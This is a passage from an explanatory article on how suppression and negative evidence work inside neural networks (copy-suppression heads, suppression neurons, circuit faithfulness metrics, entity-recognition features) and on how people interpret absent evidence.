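Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect overall, and 88.1% on the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most. Restricting only where the head reads preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore seems to come from what the head does to words other than the one it attends to.

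The evidence is strong because it covers ordinary web text rather than a single artificial task. From the sentence about the store alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the head's purpose is to lower right answers. The account still doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts, and it covers one head in a small, old model.

### Neurons that lower groups of words

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons that suppress whole groups of words. They calculated how each neuron's output would change the logit of every word, then looked at how those changes were distributed across the vocabulary. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of related words a lot and leave most others roughly unchanged, while suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Partition neurons raise the logits of one large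 part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. For example, one raises the logits of words that begin with a space and lowers those of fragments that don't.

One suppression neuron lowers the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Oddly, suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they correct the combined effect of several neurons that raise the logits of years. If those neurons add 6 to the logits when adding 4 would be more accurate, a suppression neuron can improve the prediction by subtracting 2, even when a year does come next.

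This makes such neurons easy to misinterpret. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron would probably label it "a year comes next". The label correctly describes when the neuron is active, but it would apply equally well to a neuron that raises the probability of a year.

In five versions of GPT-2 Medium with different random starting points, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was much the same in five models from the Pythia family.

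Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, extended the count to 11 models. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. They suggest that the final layers remove features no longer needed, lower the probability of unsuitable words, or adjust the confidence of the prediction.

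These are still hypotheses, because the researchers classified the neurons by their weights and didn't remove them to test what they do. In some Pythia models, the prediction became less certain in the final layers, so the suppression neurons there may be lowering the probability of an overconfident first choice rather than the probabilities of its competitors.

They also tested whether groups of these neurons are more informative than single ones. They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons and trained simple classifiers to predict from their activations whether the next fragment would be "ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, so the activation of a neuron that lowers the probability of "ing" can be a good sign that "ing" is coming.

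### Removing the current word

Some neurons suppress the word that activated them. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters, for neurons that detect a particular word. A neuron counted if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of up to five word fragments appeared, and if those fragments accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

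More than 80% of these neurons suppressed the fragments that triggered them. For example, one neuron detects "weather" in several spellings. It promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and suppresses "weather" itself.

Unlike copy suppression, removing the current word doesn't require the model to have predicted "weather" as the next word. The residual stream begins as a representation of the current word and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so it helps the model to remove the current word along the way. Researchers had mostly assumed that later additions to the stream just outweighed it. They missed the active removal because they looked only at the words each neuron promoted most.

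These neurons are in the first half of the network, and many layers process their output before it reaches the logits. A negative share for "weather" therefore doesn't prove that a neuron lowers the word's final score.

### Neurons with gates

GPT-2 and OPT use a simple kind of neuron that many newer models have replaced. A gated neuron takes two readings of the residual stream, a gate g and a second reading v, and its activation is

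Swish(g) × v, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e^−g)

Swish resembles ReLU but is slightly negative below zero. The gate is open when g is positive and closed otherwise. Suppose a neuron's second reading measures how strongly the model predicts "review", and the neuron writes along the same direction:

| Gate g | Second reading v | Activation | Effect on "review" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +3.52 | Raises |
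| 2 | −2 | −3.52 | Lowers |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | Lowers |
| −1 | −2 | +0.54 | Raises |

The same neuron can therefore make a word more or less likely. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool for analysing all four combinations of signs, because the combinations have quite different functions in some neurons.

An earlier study by Gerstner and Schütze (2025), *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared what each neuron reads with what it writes in 12 gated models. Neurons in the early and middle layers typically strengthened the direction they detected, while those in the last few layers tended to weaken it. This fits the idea that models remove unneeded information at the end. But in GPT-2 the neurons that weaken the direction they detect are mostly in early layers, as are the word-removing neurons in OPT, so results from these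 two models may not apply to gated models.

One of their examples is a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes "these" when the model predicts words like "today" or "nowadays" but doesn't yet predict "these". This makes sense because "these days" has a similar meaning. OLMo has no bias terms, so the absence of "these" can't activate the neuron on its own, but the predictions of "today" and "nowadays" can provide the positive input, as the setter's snout did for the dog breeds. The researchers chose this neuron because it seemed easy to interpret, and they don't consider their interpretation definitive.

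### When writing against a feature isn't rejection

Earlier researchers found that neighbouring layers in language models partly cancel each other's contributions. They suggested that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. However, a component that counteracts a feature isn't necessarily filtering it out as unsuitable.

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found a simpler cause in ten gated models. Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at any given word, and a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the neuron's second reading. Most neurons in the middle layers write roughly along the direction they read, so when their gates are closed, they subtract a little of it, as in the third row of the table. Together, thousands of these small subtractions shrink the average direction by 15% to 46%, although some directions grow.

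If the next layer were rejecting particular proposals, it should shrink the previous layer's contribution more than it shrinks an unrelated one. The researchers therefore compared that contribution with the one the previous layer had made at a different word in the text. In all ten models, the next layer shrank this unrelated contribution slightly more. Like the random patches that Hesse and colleagues pasted into photographs, this comparison separates a specific effect from a general one.

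The researchers then trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B further while gradually setting the negative part of Swish to zero. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions, which is negative when they cancel, went from −0.184 to +0.021. It ended at −0.170 in a copy trained the same way with Swish unchanged. The altered model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, so the negative part has some use to a model that has learned to rely on it.

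*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives more direct evidence that models use negative inputs to the activation function. Setting only these inputs to zero in a small group of neurons sharply reduced performance on grammar tests, while performance on other tasks fell less.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's result applies to averages over directions, so a gated model may still suppress particular features selectively. Copy suppression is selective, because attention head L10H7 lowers the score of the word it attends to more than the scores of almost all other words. A negative contribution is therefore better evidence of suppression when researchers have shown that unrelated words or features aren't lowered as much.

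Looped models, which run the same layers several times before they answer, may suppress answers at the end of every loop rather than only at the end of the whole computation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these models repeat the stages of an ordinary model within each loop. In one model, Ouro, the early layers of later loops turned a nearly finished prediction back into a more general representation. The study tracked attention and the accuracy of intermediate predictions but didn't count suppression neurons, so suppression at the end of every loop remains a guess.

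### Models learn to copy before they learn to suppress

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested three Pythia models on the task with Mary and John at different points in training. The models started near chance and then got worse because they came to prefer "John", the repeated name, as expected of a model that copies without suppressing. At its lowest point, after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, chose the correct name only 32% of the time. Its general ability to predict text kept improving during this period, so the usual measure of progress didn't reveal the problem.

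The same dip appeared in nine other training runs of the smallest model, which used different random starting points or data orders. It also appeared with new names and sentences.

To find the cause, the researchers selected attention heads that seemed harmful at the low point. They replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences with no repeated name. This moved the logit difference towards the right name in all three models. They then changed the name that these heads read at the first "John", but not at the second. The heads' contribution shifted towards the new name, which shows that they copy whichever name they read.

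The researchers also identified the head that helped the right name most at the end of training and examined it at the low point. In the smallest model, this head eventually puts 93% of its attention on the second "John" and strongly lowers that name's score. At the low point, it put less than 1% of its attention there and hardly lowered the score. Only 1,000 steps later, as the model began to recover, that attention had risen to 85%.

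In the most convincing experiment, Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's parameters from the fully trained model into the same head at the low point and left everything else unchanged.

| Model | Logit difference at the low point | After the transplant | Share of the later improvement | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35.3% | 69% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.70 | +1.88 | 67.9% | 89% |
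| Pythia 1B | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% | 81% |

One head was therefore enough to make all three models prefer the right name on most sentences. Other parts also matter, since replacing this head in the fully trained models weakened their preference for the right name but still left them correct 78% to 99% of the time.

The smallest model also came to depend on information about the repetition, which had hurt its performance earlier in training. When the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with random numbers, the logit difference rose by 0.92 at the low point but fell by 4.13 at the end of training.

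The suppressing heads in these models may not work like L10H7. Dahiya and Blondin selected heads that help the model predict the right name, whereas L10H7 makes that name less likely on the same task. They didn't test whether the selected heads suppress any word that earlier layers have copied, or only repeated names.

It also isn't clear why copying comes first. Suppression may be of little use until a model has something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training data. Two GPT-2 models showed the same order, but the detailed evidence comes from the three Pythia models.

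### When a model doesn't recognize a name

A missing suppressor can also make a model decline to answer. According to the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a mechanism that distinguishes familiar people from unfamiliar ones. When someone asks about a person, this mechanism determines whether the model answers or says that it doesn't know.

Declining is the default. Features for "can't answer" are active unless features for a known entity inhibit them. A simplified version is

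can't answer = ReLU(1 − k)

where k measures how strongly the model recognizes the name. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, k might be 1.5, so "can't answer" is zero and the model can name his sport. For the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, k is 0, so "can't answer" stays at 1. This is the same construction as the unit that was active on every picture without a spaniel.

To test this, Anthropic's researchers activated the known-entity features on the question about Batkin, or inhibited the "can't answer" features. In both cases, the model stopped declining and claimed that he plays chess. Removing the default response didn't give the model the knowledge to answer, so it made up the claim.

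They suggest that this can also happen without intervention. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the particular fact, the known-entity features may still switch off the default of declining to answer, so the model gives a made-up answer.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al.) used sparse autoencoders to find a related mechanism in Google's Gemma models. Some latents were active on the names of entities the model could recall facts about, and others on the names of entities it couldn't. Steering along these latents' directions made the model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. Steering also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question, so the directions affect more than the decision to refuse.

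The latents for unknown names show that an absence can appear as an active feature. Whether an explanation of active features misses an absence can therefore depend on the layer it describes.

The sparse autoencoders came from a version of the model before chat training, but the directions still affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that chat training reused an existing ability to recognize names. A small test on the EA Forum, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, shows how failing to recognize a name might lead to a less confident guess, rather than a refusal, when a model simply continues a sentence. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model gave "basketball" a probability of 72.8%. For Michael Batkin, its first choice was "golf", at 12.1%.

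*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that default negative answers aren't limited to names. It examines whether a model can detect that researchers have added a concept to its activations. Some features in the later layers, which the paper calls gates, are associated with the answer "no". One of them is most active just before "no" and similar responses, and becomes less active as the researchers add more of a concept.

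This pattern was much weaker in the model before it was trained as an assistant, so this training probably helped to develop it. The pattern was still prominent in a version altered to remove refusals, so it seems to be separate from the usual mechanism for refusing requests. For this gate, though, the correlation with detection was modest (−0.33), so other features may also influence the answer.

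## What goes wrong when an explanation leaves suppression out?

A list of only the evidence for an answer is often enough to predict that answer, but it is less reliable for repairing a model or finding out how much each part contributes. Researchers have measured the errors caused by ignoring suppression in both image classifiers and language models.

### A bias that survives as an absence

In ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs, coloured stickers often appear next to benign (harmless) lesions. A classifier trained on these photographs may rely on the sticker instead of the lesion. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias to study it. They added an artificial sticker to every benign training image and to no malignant ones, then trained a network with one output for "benign" and one for "malignant".

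A common remedy is to penalize the network during training for relying on the sticker. An attribution method scores the sticker's pixels, and training minimizes

classification error + 2λ × (average size of the sticker's attribution to "benign")

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The malignant training images have no stickers, so this penalty never affects the malignant output, which can keep a negative weight on stickers. For example, suppose e measures how malignant a lesion looks, c is 1 if there is a sticker and 0 otherwise, and the network computes

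benign: 2c − e

malignant: e − 2c

The penalty removes 2c from the first line only, so a sticker is no longer evidence for "benign", but its absence is still evidence for "malignant". Without a sticker, a lesion with e = 0.5 scores 0.5 for "malignant" and −0.5 for "benign". With a sticker, its malignant score falls to −1.5 while its benign score stays at −0.5, so the answer becomes "benign".

Hesse and colleagues therefore split the penalty between the two outputs:

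classification error + λ × (average size for "benign" + average size for "malignant")

The added term is a non-target attribution because it explains the malignant score on a benign image. The networks were tested on images with the same bias as in training, images without stickers, and images where only the malignant lesions had stickers. The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs.

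| Training | Same bias | No stickers | Reversed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images, no penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Biased images, penalty on "benign" | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Biased images, penalty on both outputs | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased images | not reported | 0.81 | not reported |

The penalty on both outputs brought accuracy on images without stickers up to that of a network trained without the bias. The reversed images show that some of the bias remains, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed it. Adding a sticker reduced the share of malignant lesions the network recognized from 88% to 43% with both penalties, and from 88% to 17% with the usual penalty. We don't know what score full removal would produce, since a sticker might confuse even a network trained on unbiased images.

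A weaker bias was harder to notice. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the bias to half of the training images, accuracy without stickers was 0.82 with no penalty and 0.83 with either penalty, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no problem. On the reversed images, accuracy was 0.41 without a penalty, 0.46 with the usual one and 0.64 with both. In a vision transformer trained with the full bias, penalizing the second output helped less, raising accuracy on the reversed images from 0.56 to 0.60.

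The experiment may not require the idea of absence. The classifier picks the higher of two scores, so the sticker matters only through its effect on the difference between them. Penalizing that effect would cover both outputs at once, but Hesse and colleagues didn't compare their method with this simpler one. They also chose λ using accuracy on unbiased images, which someone with only a biased collection wouldn't have.

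### Removing a part changes the parts around it

Ablation measures a part's importance by removing it and seeing how far the score falls, but suppression can distort the result. In the task with Mary and John, three attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy "Mary" to the output. Two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, lower the score for "Mary" because earlier parts of the model have predicted that name. If a researcher removes the copying heads, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the score can fall by less than the copying heads contributed.

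McDougall and colleagues also studied backup heads, which pay less attention to a name when the copying heads have already copied it. Once those heads are gone, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves. Researchers call such compensation self-repair. Here is an example with made-up contributions to the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

| Part | Intact model | Copying heads removed | Change in later parts |
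|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | +3 | 0 | |
| Negative heads | −2 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| Backup heads | 0 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Everything else | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | +2 |

The copying heads contributed 3 points, but removing them lowers the total by only 1. If x_c is the contribution of a later part c before the removal and y_c is its contribution afterwards, its share of the self-repair is

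(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all the later parts. In the example, the negative heads' share is 0.8 / 2 = 40%. McDougall and colleagues measured almost the same share, 39%, for the two negative heads in GPT-2 Small.

The 1-point drop measures how much worse the model does without the copying heads, not how much those heads contributed to the original answer. A search that ranks parts by ablation could overlook them.

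Negative heads can hide each other's effects in the same way. If L10H7 is missing, the word it would have suppressed keeps its high score, and L11H10 suppresses that word more than it otherwise would. On ordinary web text, up to half of L10H7's indirect effect on prediction error ran through L11H10.

The 39% figure comes from one artificial task in a small model, and McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain what activates the backup heads. But the arithmetic applies to any model in which a later part responds to an earlier part's output.

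### What happens without the brakes

Removing suppressing heads can make a model look better while introducing a new bias. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. A prompt might label pleasant sentences "foo" and complaints "bar", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

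In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads find earlier sentences of the same class as the new one and copy their labels. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the score of the label that appeared most recently. Removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22.

The brakes counteract the readers' bias towards recent examples, although they look purely harmful if judged by the margin alone. Without them, the model is biased towards whichever label came last. An explanation that described only the readers would therefore predict a bias that the intact model mostly avoids. The correction works on average but not on every prompt. Reordering the examples left the mean margin unchanged but shifted the margin by more than 1 on half of the prompts.

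### Circuits that outperform the model

Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a subset of a model's parts and connections that is supposed to produce it. To test a circuit, they keep its activations and replace everything outside it, for example with the values from a different input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, define a circuit's faithfulness as

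faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(model) − m(empty)]

where m is usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, and "empty" means that nothing has been kept. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the model does.

With the made-up contributions from before, and assuming that they simply add up, four possible circuits would score as follows:

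| Parts kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 3 | 1.00 |
| Copying heads and everything else that helps | 5 | 1.67 |
| Copying heads and negative heads | 1 | 0.33 |
| All parts | 3 | 1.00 |

A circuit made of every part that helps the right answer is more confident than the full model. Yet the copying heads alone get a perfect faithfulness score, because the effects of the parts left out happen to cancel out. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the more general point that a faithful circuit can still lack important components, including ones that inhibit the right answer.

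Mueller and colleagues found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they introduced two measures. Both cover circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness. It rewards finding parts that help, so the circuits include the connections with the highest signed scores first.

- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1. It rewards matching the model, so the circuits include the connections with the largest scores first, whether positive or negative.

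Comparing the two shows how much the negative connections matter. The average distance from 1 can't be smaller than the distance between the average and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 3.20 must have a CMD of at least 2.20. The table applies this bound to the benchmark's results for one scoring method, which estimates each connection's effect with integrated gradients.

| Model and task | CPR, most helpful first | Lowest possible CMD for those circuits | CMD, largest effects first |
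|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, names | 3.20 | 2.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 2.08 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Small, names | 1.85 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On the task with two names, choosing parts of the model only by how much they help gives circuits that prefer the right name far more strongly than the full model does. The effect of sign is much less clear on the other two tasks. CPR can also be near 1 when small circuits fall short of the model and larger ones exceed it.

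Gao and Gao's circuit also outperformed the model, even though it included many known brakes. At the last position of the prompt, they kept 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 attention heads and replaced the outputs of the rest. The margin rose by 0.89 with symbol labels, compared with 0.55 in the intact model, and by 1.26 with rare-word labels, compared with 1.14. If the model with no heads kept counts as the empty circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is about 2.3 for both kinds of label. Gao and Gao attribute this to the omitted late-layer heads, which on balance act as brakes.

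### Too many negative parts

Including negative components doesn't always make a circuit more faithful. In the made-up example, the copying heads and negative heads together have a faithfulness of only 0.33, because the circuit omits the smaller contributions that offset the suppression. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because this effect leads the measure to penalize a method for correctly identifying strong negative components.

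To find a better balance, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful connections and chose the rest by size of effect. For GPT-2 Small on the names task, this reduced the CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. Results also improved for two of the five other combinations of model and task, but got worse for three. The best share varied between combinations, so they had to tune it each time.

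In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a version combining several of these changes matched or slightly improved on the standard method in most cases. But its CMD for Llama on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the standard method. There is no reliable way yet to decide how many negative connections to include.

A connection's score can change sign depending on the data sample. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 Small on the names task were positive in some samples and negative in others, as were 6.5% in Qwen on multiple-choice questions. Filtering out these unstable connections doesn't reliably help. It reduced Gemma's CMD on the names task from 0.056 to 0.035 but raised Qwen's from 0.025 to 0.285.

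The choice of measure also affects which negative components a search can find. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 1%. Adding 2 to its logit raises the probability to about 7%, but subtracting 2 lowers it only to about 0.1%, so a search based on changes in probability will tend to miss suppressors. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that measures based on raw probability can miss negative components, and reports that no single combination of method and measure recovers the whole known circuit for the names task.

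Choosing the more faithful circuit can also mean choosing the wrong one for reasons unrelated to sign. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of the same size from the same search method and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did the task worse on new examples. In one group of such pairs, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A good faithfulness score is therefore limited evidence that a circuit has the right parts, whether or not it includes the negative ones.

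### Features that never became active

Suppression can be so strong that it leaves no active feature to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, introduced attribution graphs. The method replaces a model's MLP layers with a large set of sparsely active features, like those of a sparse autoencoder. The graph for a prompt shows the active features and how much each one contributes to the others and to the answer.

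A contribution in the graph is the source feature's activation times a weight, so an inactive source contributes zero. An inactive target doesn't appear, and neither do the features that suppressed it. For the question about Michael Jordan, features for a known entity keep the "can't answer" features at zero, so the default graph can show how the model arrived at "basketball" but not why it didn't decline to answer.

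Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that this gives up part of the method's appeal, the ability to explore a model without a hypothesis. They suggest comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the unfamiliar Michael Batkin, and studying the features that are active on at least one of them.

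They also propose searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the simplified formula ReLU(1 − k), removing the known-entity feature changes k from 1.5 to 0, and "can't answer" switches on. The search would miss a feature with two suppressors if either could keep it off alone. For example, if k₁ and k₂ both equal 1, ReLU(1 − k₁ − k₂) stays at zero when only one of them is removed.

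Looking at the weights between features across all prompts only partly solves the problem. Many of those weights are interference from crowded features, and a natural way to filter them out is to keep only the weights between features that are active together. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the filter would discard the weight responsible for the suppression.

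The scoring methods in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark can give an inactive part a nonzero score, because they use its activation on a second input as a baseline. But the basic version uses a single gradient, which is zero when a ReLU is strongly suppressed, so cases like "can't answer" need the integrated-gradients version. With the Batkin prompt as the baseline for the Jordan prompt, this version gives the known-entity feature a score of −1, which equals the change in "can't answer".

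Gao and Gao's more recent study compared paired prompts, one in which every label appeared twice and one in which every label appeared once. When no label repeated, one reader head in Qwen3-4B put 91% of its attention on the first word of the prompt and copied no label. Adding the missing "a label has repeated" signal to the model's activations reduced that share to 37% and raised the margin by 0.58. The researchers couldn't have found this signal from the prompt without repeated labels alone, and to make the comparison they had to think of varying repetition.

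### When the positive evidence is enough

Explanations that include suppression can need extra computation, and their negative scores can be noisy, as with non-target attribution. They are also harder to read. Ameisen and colleagues already prune their graphs to the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the answer. This leaves roughly a tenth of the features and a five-hundredth of the connections, but the graphs still take considerable time and effort to understand. Adding even a small fraction of the tens of millions of inactive features would undo much of that simplification.

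Many decisions would be the same without suppression. In the patch test on ResNet-50, for example, suppression alone changed only 8.2% of classifications. On the names task, the negative heads in GPT-2 Small lower the score of "Mary" without changing the model's first choice. Someone who knew only about the copying heads would predict the right name but overestimate how strongly the model prefers it.

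## How do people interpret negative evidence?

Including suppression in an explanation helps only if readers notice it and interpret it correctly. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people and other animals are slow to discover that something is missing, but people judge fairly well what an absence means once someone points it out. Researchers who study AI explanations have mostly tested a different kind of negative evidence, facts that are present and count against an answer. Their results are mixed and depend on whether a study measures how well people read the explanation, how well they predict the model's behavior, or how good their own decisions are.

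### Presence is easier to learn than absence

Robert Sainsbury and H. M. Jenkins trained pigeons to distinguish two displays, only one of which led to food. The displays were identical except for a small mark on one of them. In *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, Sainsbury (1969) reported that pigeons learned the difference if the mark was on the rewarded display, but not if it was on the other one. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. It also occurs when the displays predict a shock instead of food.

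Newman, Wolff and Hearst found the feature-positive effect in human adults in 1980. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986), the distinguishing feature was a pair of matching letters on one side of a card. Adults needed significantly fewer trials when the match identified the correct cards than when it identified the incorrect ones. Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom demonstration, rather than a controlled study, that uses pairs of numbers. The vast majority of students work out the rule within ten trials when the presence of a feature defines the correct choice, but almost nobody works it out within 20 when its absence does.

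One explanation is that one group of pigeons has a better sign of food to follow than the other. Between trials, the key is dark and no food comes. If the mark is on the rewarded display, it appears only when food is available, so it is a perfect sign. If the mark is on the unrewarded display, the best visible sign of food is the lit key, which is also lit on unrewarded trials. An animal that follows the best visible sign will solve the first problem but not the second.

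In *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, Hearst and Wolff (1989) tested whether this is the whole explanation. They removed the gaps between trials, so the appearance of a white square on a green key predicted food exactly as well as its disappearance did. They counted how many pigeons made at least 90% of their pecks during the food periods rather than during comparable periods without food. When the food periods were short, all seven pigeons for which the square's appearance signalled food reached this level by the fourth day, compared with one of the seven for which its disappearance did. When food was available for half of the session, seven of ten pigeons in the appearance group and two of ten in the disappearance group reached it by the tenth day. Three further experiments, which also used sounds and diffuse lights, gave similar results, so presence seems to have an advantage of its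 own.

The effect has limits. Pigeons improved more slowly when food depended on a disappearance, but they did improve. In another experiment, the effect reversed when the mark covered 7% of the display instead of 0.5%. An attempt to reproduce earlier results with young children failed.

People also take longer to find a missing feature than a present one. They can spot a circle with a line through it among plain circles equally fast however many plain circles there are, but finding the one plain circle among circles with lines takes longer with every circle added.

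In the learning experiments, people and pigeons had to discover the rule themselves. Someone looking through heatmaps of Irish setters to work out how a classifier recognizes them has a similar task, because none of the heatmaps marks the absence of a spaniel. The experiments therefore give a reason to mention the absence explicitly, but they don't show that people will understand the explanation.

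### What a "not" costs

Negative sentences take extra effort to check. In a 1972 experiment by Herbert Clark and William Chase, people read a sentence such as "star isn't above plus", looked at a picture of the two symbols and decided whether the sentence was true. A negation added more than half a second to answers that otherwise took about two seconds, and it led to more errors.

Clark and Chase suggested that people store the sentence "The star isn't above the plus" as "star above plus" with the label "false" attached. They compare "star above plus" with the picture and then take the label into account. If the star is above the plus, the first part matches and only the label requires extra work. If the plus is above the star, the first part doesn't match either, so people have two corrections to make. The model therefore predicted that people would take longest over true negative sentences,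 and they did. "There is no spaniel's snout", said of a photograph of a setter, is also a true negative sentence.

Context can reduce this difficulty. In 1965, Peter Wason showed people eight circles, all but one the same colour, such as seven red and one blue. People found it easier to deny that the blue circle was red than to deny that one of the red circles was blue. In a 2008 study of brain activity, Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg had people read natural negative statements, such as that scuba diving isn't very dangerous with proper equipment. Readers' brains responded differently to true and false versions right away, just as they did for sentences without a negation. This immediate difference didn't appear when the sentence denied something nobody would assume, such as that bulletproof vests are dangerous.

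A negative statement is therefore easiest to understand when it corrects something the reader might otherwise expect. "No spaniel's snout" should make sense to someone deciding between two reddish-brown gundogs, while "no fire engine" would probably puzzle them. None of these experiments used explanations of AI models, so applying their results to such explanations is an extrapolation.

### People can reason well from silence

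A failure to find evidence can be informative, as with the missing bear tracks, and people seem to be sensitive to when it is. Logic textbooks, however, traditionally list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. The standard example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

In 2004, Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn tested how people interpret negative evidence, using short dialogues about whether a drug has side effects. One speaker tried to convince the other that the drug had side effects, or that it had none, by citing either one experiment or fifty with that result. The other speaker initially believed the opposite, either strongly or weakly. Participants rated how convinced that speaker should now be.

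The ratings mostly followed the rules of probability. Participants found fifty experiments more convincing than one, even when the experiments had found nothing, and the argument worked better against a weak belief than against a strong one. They also found positive evidence more convincing than negative evidence, which can be reasonable. For example, the detector that caught half of all spaniels was more informative when it fired than when it didn't. But negative results add up, so if each experiment were as reliable as that detector, five independent negative results would lower the chance of side effects from 0.5 to about 0.05.

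In a 2007 paper, Hahn and Oaksford explained why the argument about ghosts is so much weaker. "Nobody has proved that they don't exist" is true whether people have looked carefully and found no proof or nobody has looked. The argument about the drug avoids this problem because one of its premises is that someone carried out the experiments.

A bar in a chart or a sentence can show that a spaniel detector didn't activate without showing whether the dog's head was in view or how many spaniels the detector usually misses. Most explanations of AI models leave out this kind of information, so readers who could weigh the evidence sensibly may lack what they need to do so.

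### Reading a chart with negative bars

A weight-of-evidence chart presents each fact as support for or against a hypothesis. The method comes from statistics and uses the same log-odds scale as the example of the 90% spaniel detector:

weight of evidence = ln [ P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false) ]

This gives the inactive detector the weight of −2.2 calculated earlier. Unlike the Shapley value, this weight doesn't shrink when spaniels are rare. The chart separately shows how common spaniels are.

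Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, had ten machine-learning practitioners use such charts to answer questions about a model that sorts news articles into six categories, such as "Business" and "Lifestyle". Most understood the idea, but some confused negative evidence with negative input values, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The two concepts are easy to confuse, but an article's negative sentiment score of −0.3, for example, might count in favour of "Business".

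The charts could also explain in steps why the model had rejected the other categories. In a medical example, the first step explains why a disease is viral rather than bacterial, and the second why it is flu rather than another viral disease. Seven of the ten practitioners correctly answered questions about why the model hadn't chosen certain categories. This is encouraging because a model with many categories has too many alternatives to compare one by one. But the study was small, had no comparison group and began with a tutorial of about 40 minutes.

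A much larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), tested 438 people, most of them not experts. Participants saw the recommendations of a model that approves or rejects loans. Each person saw one of six kinds of chart and answered questions about the model's decision, the most important attribute, and which attributes pushed the decision towards yes or no.

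| Chart | What it shows | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
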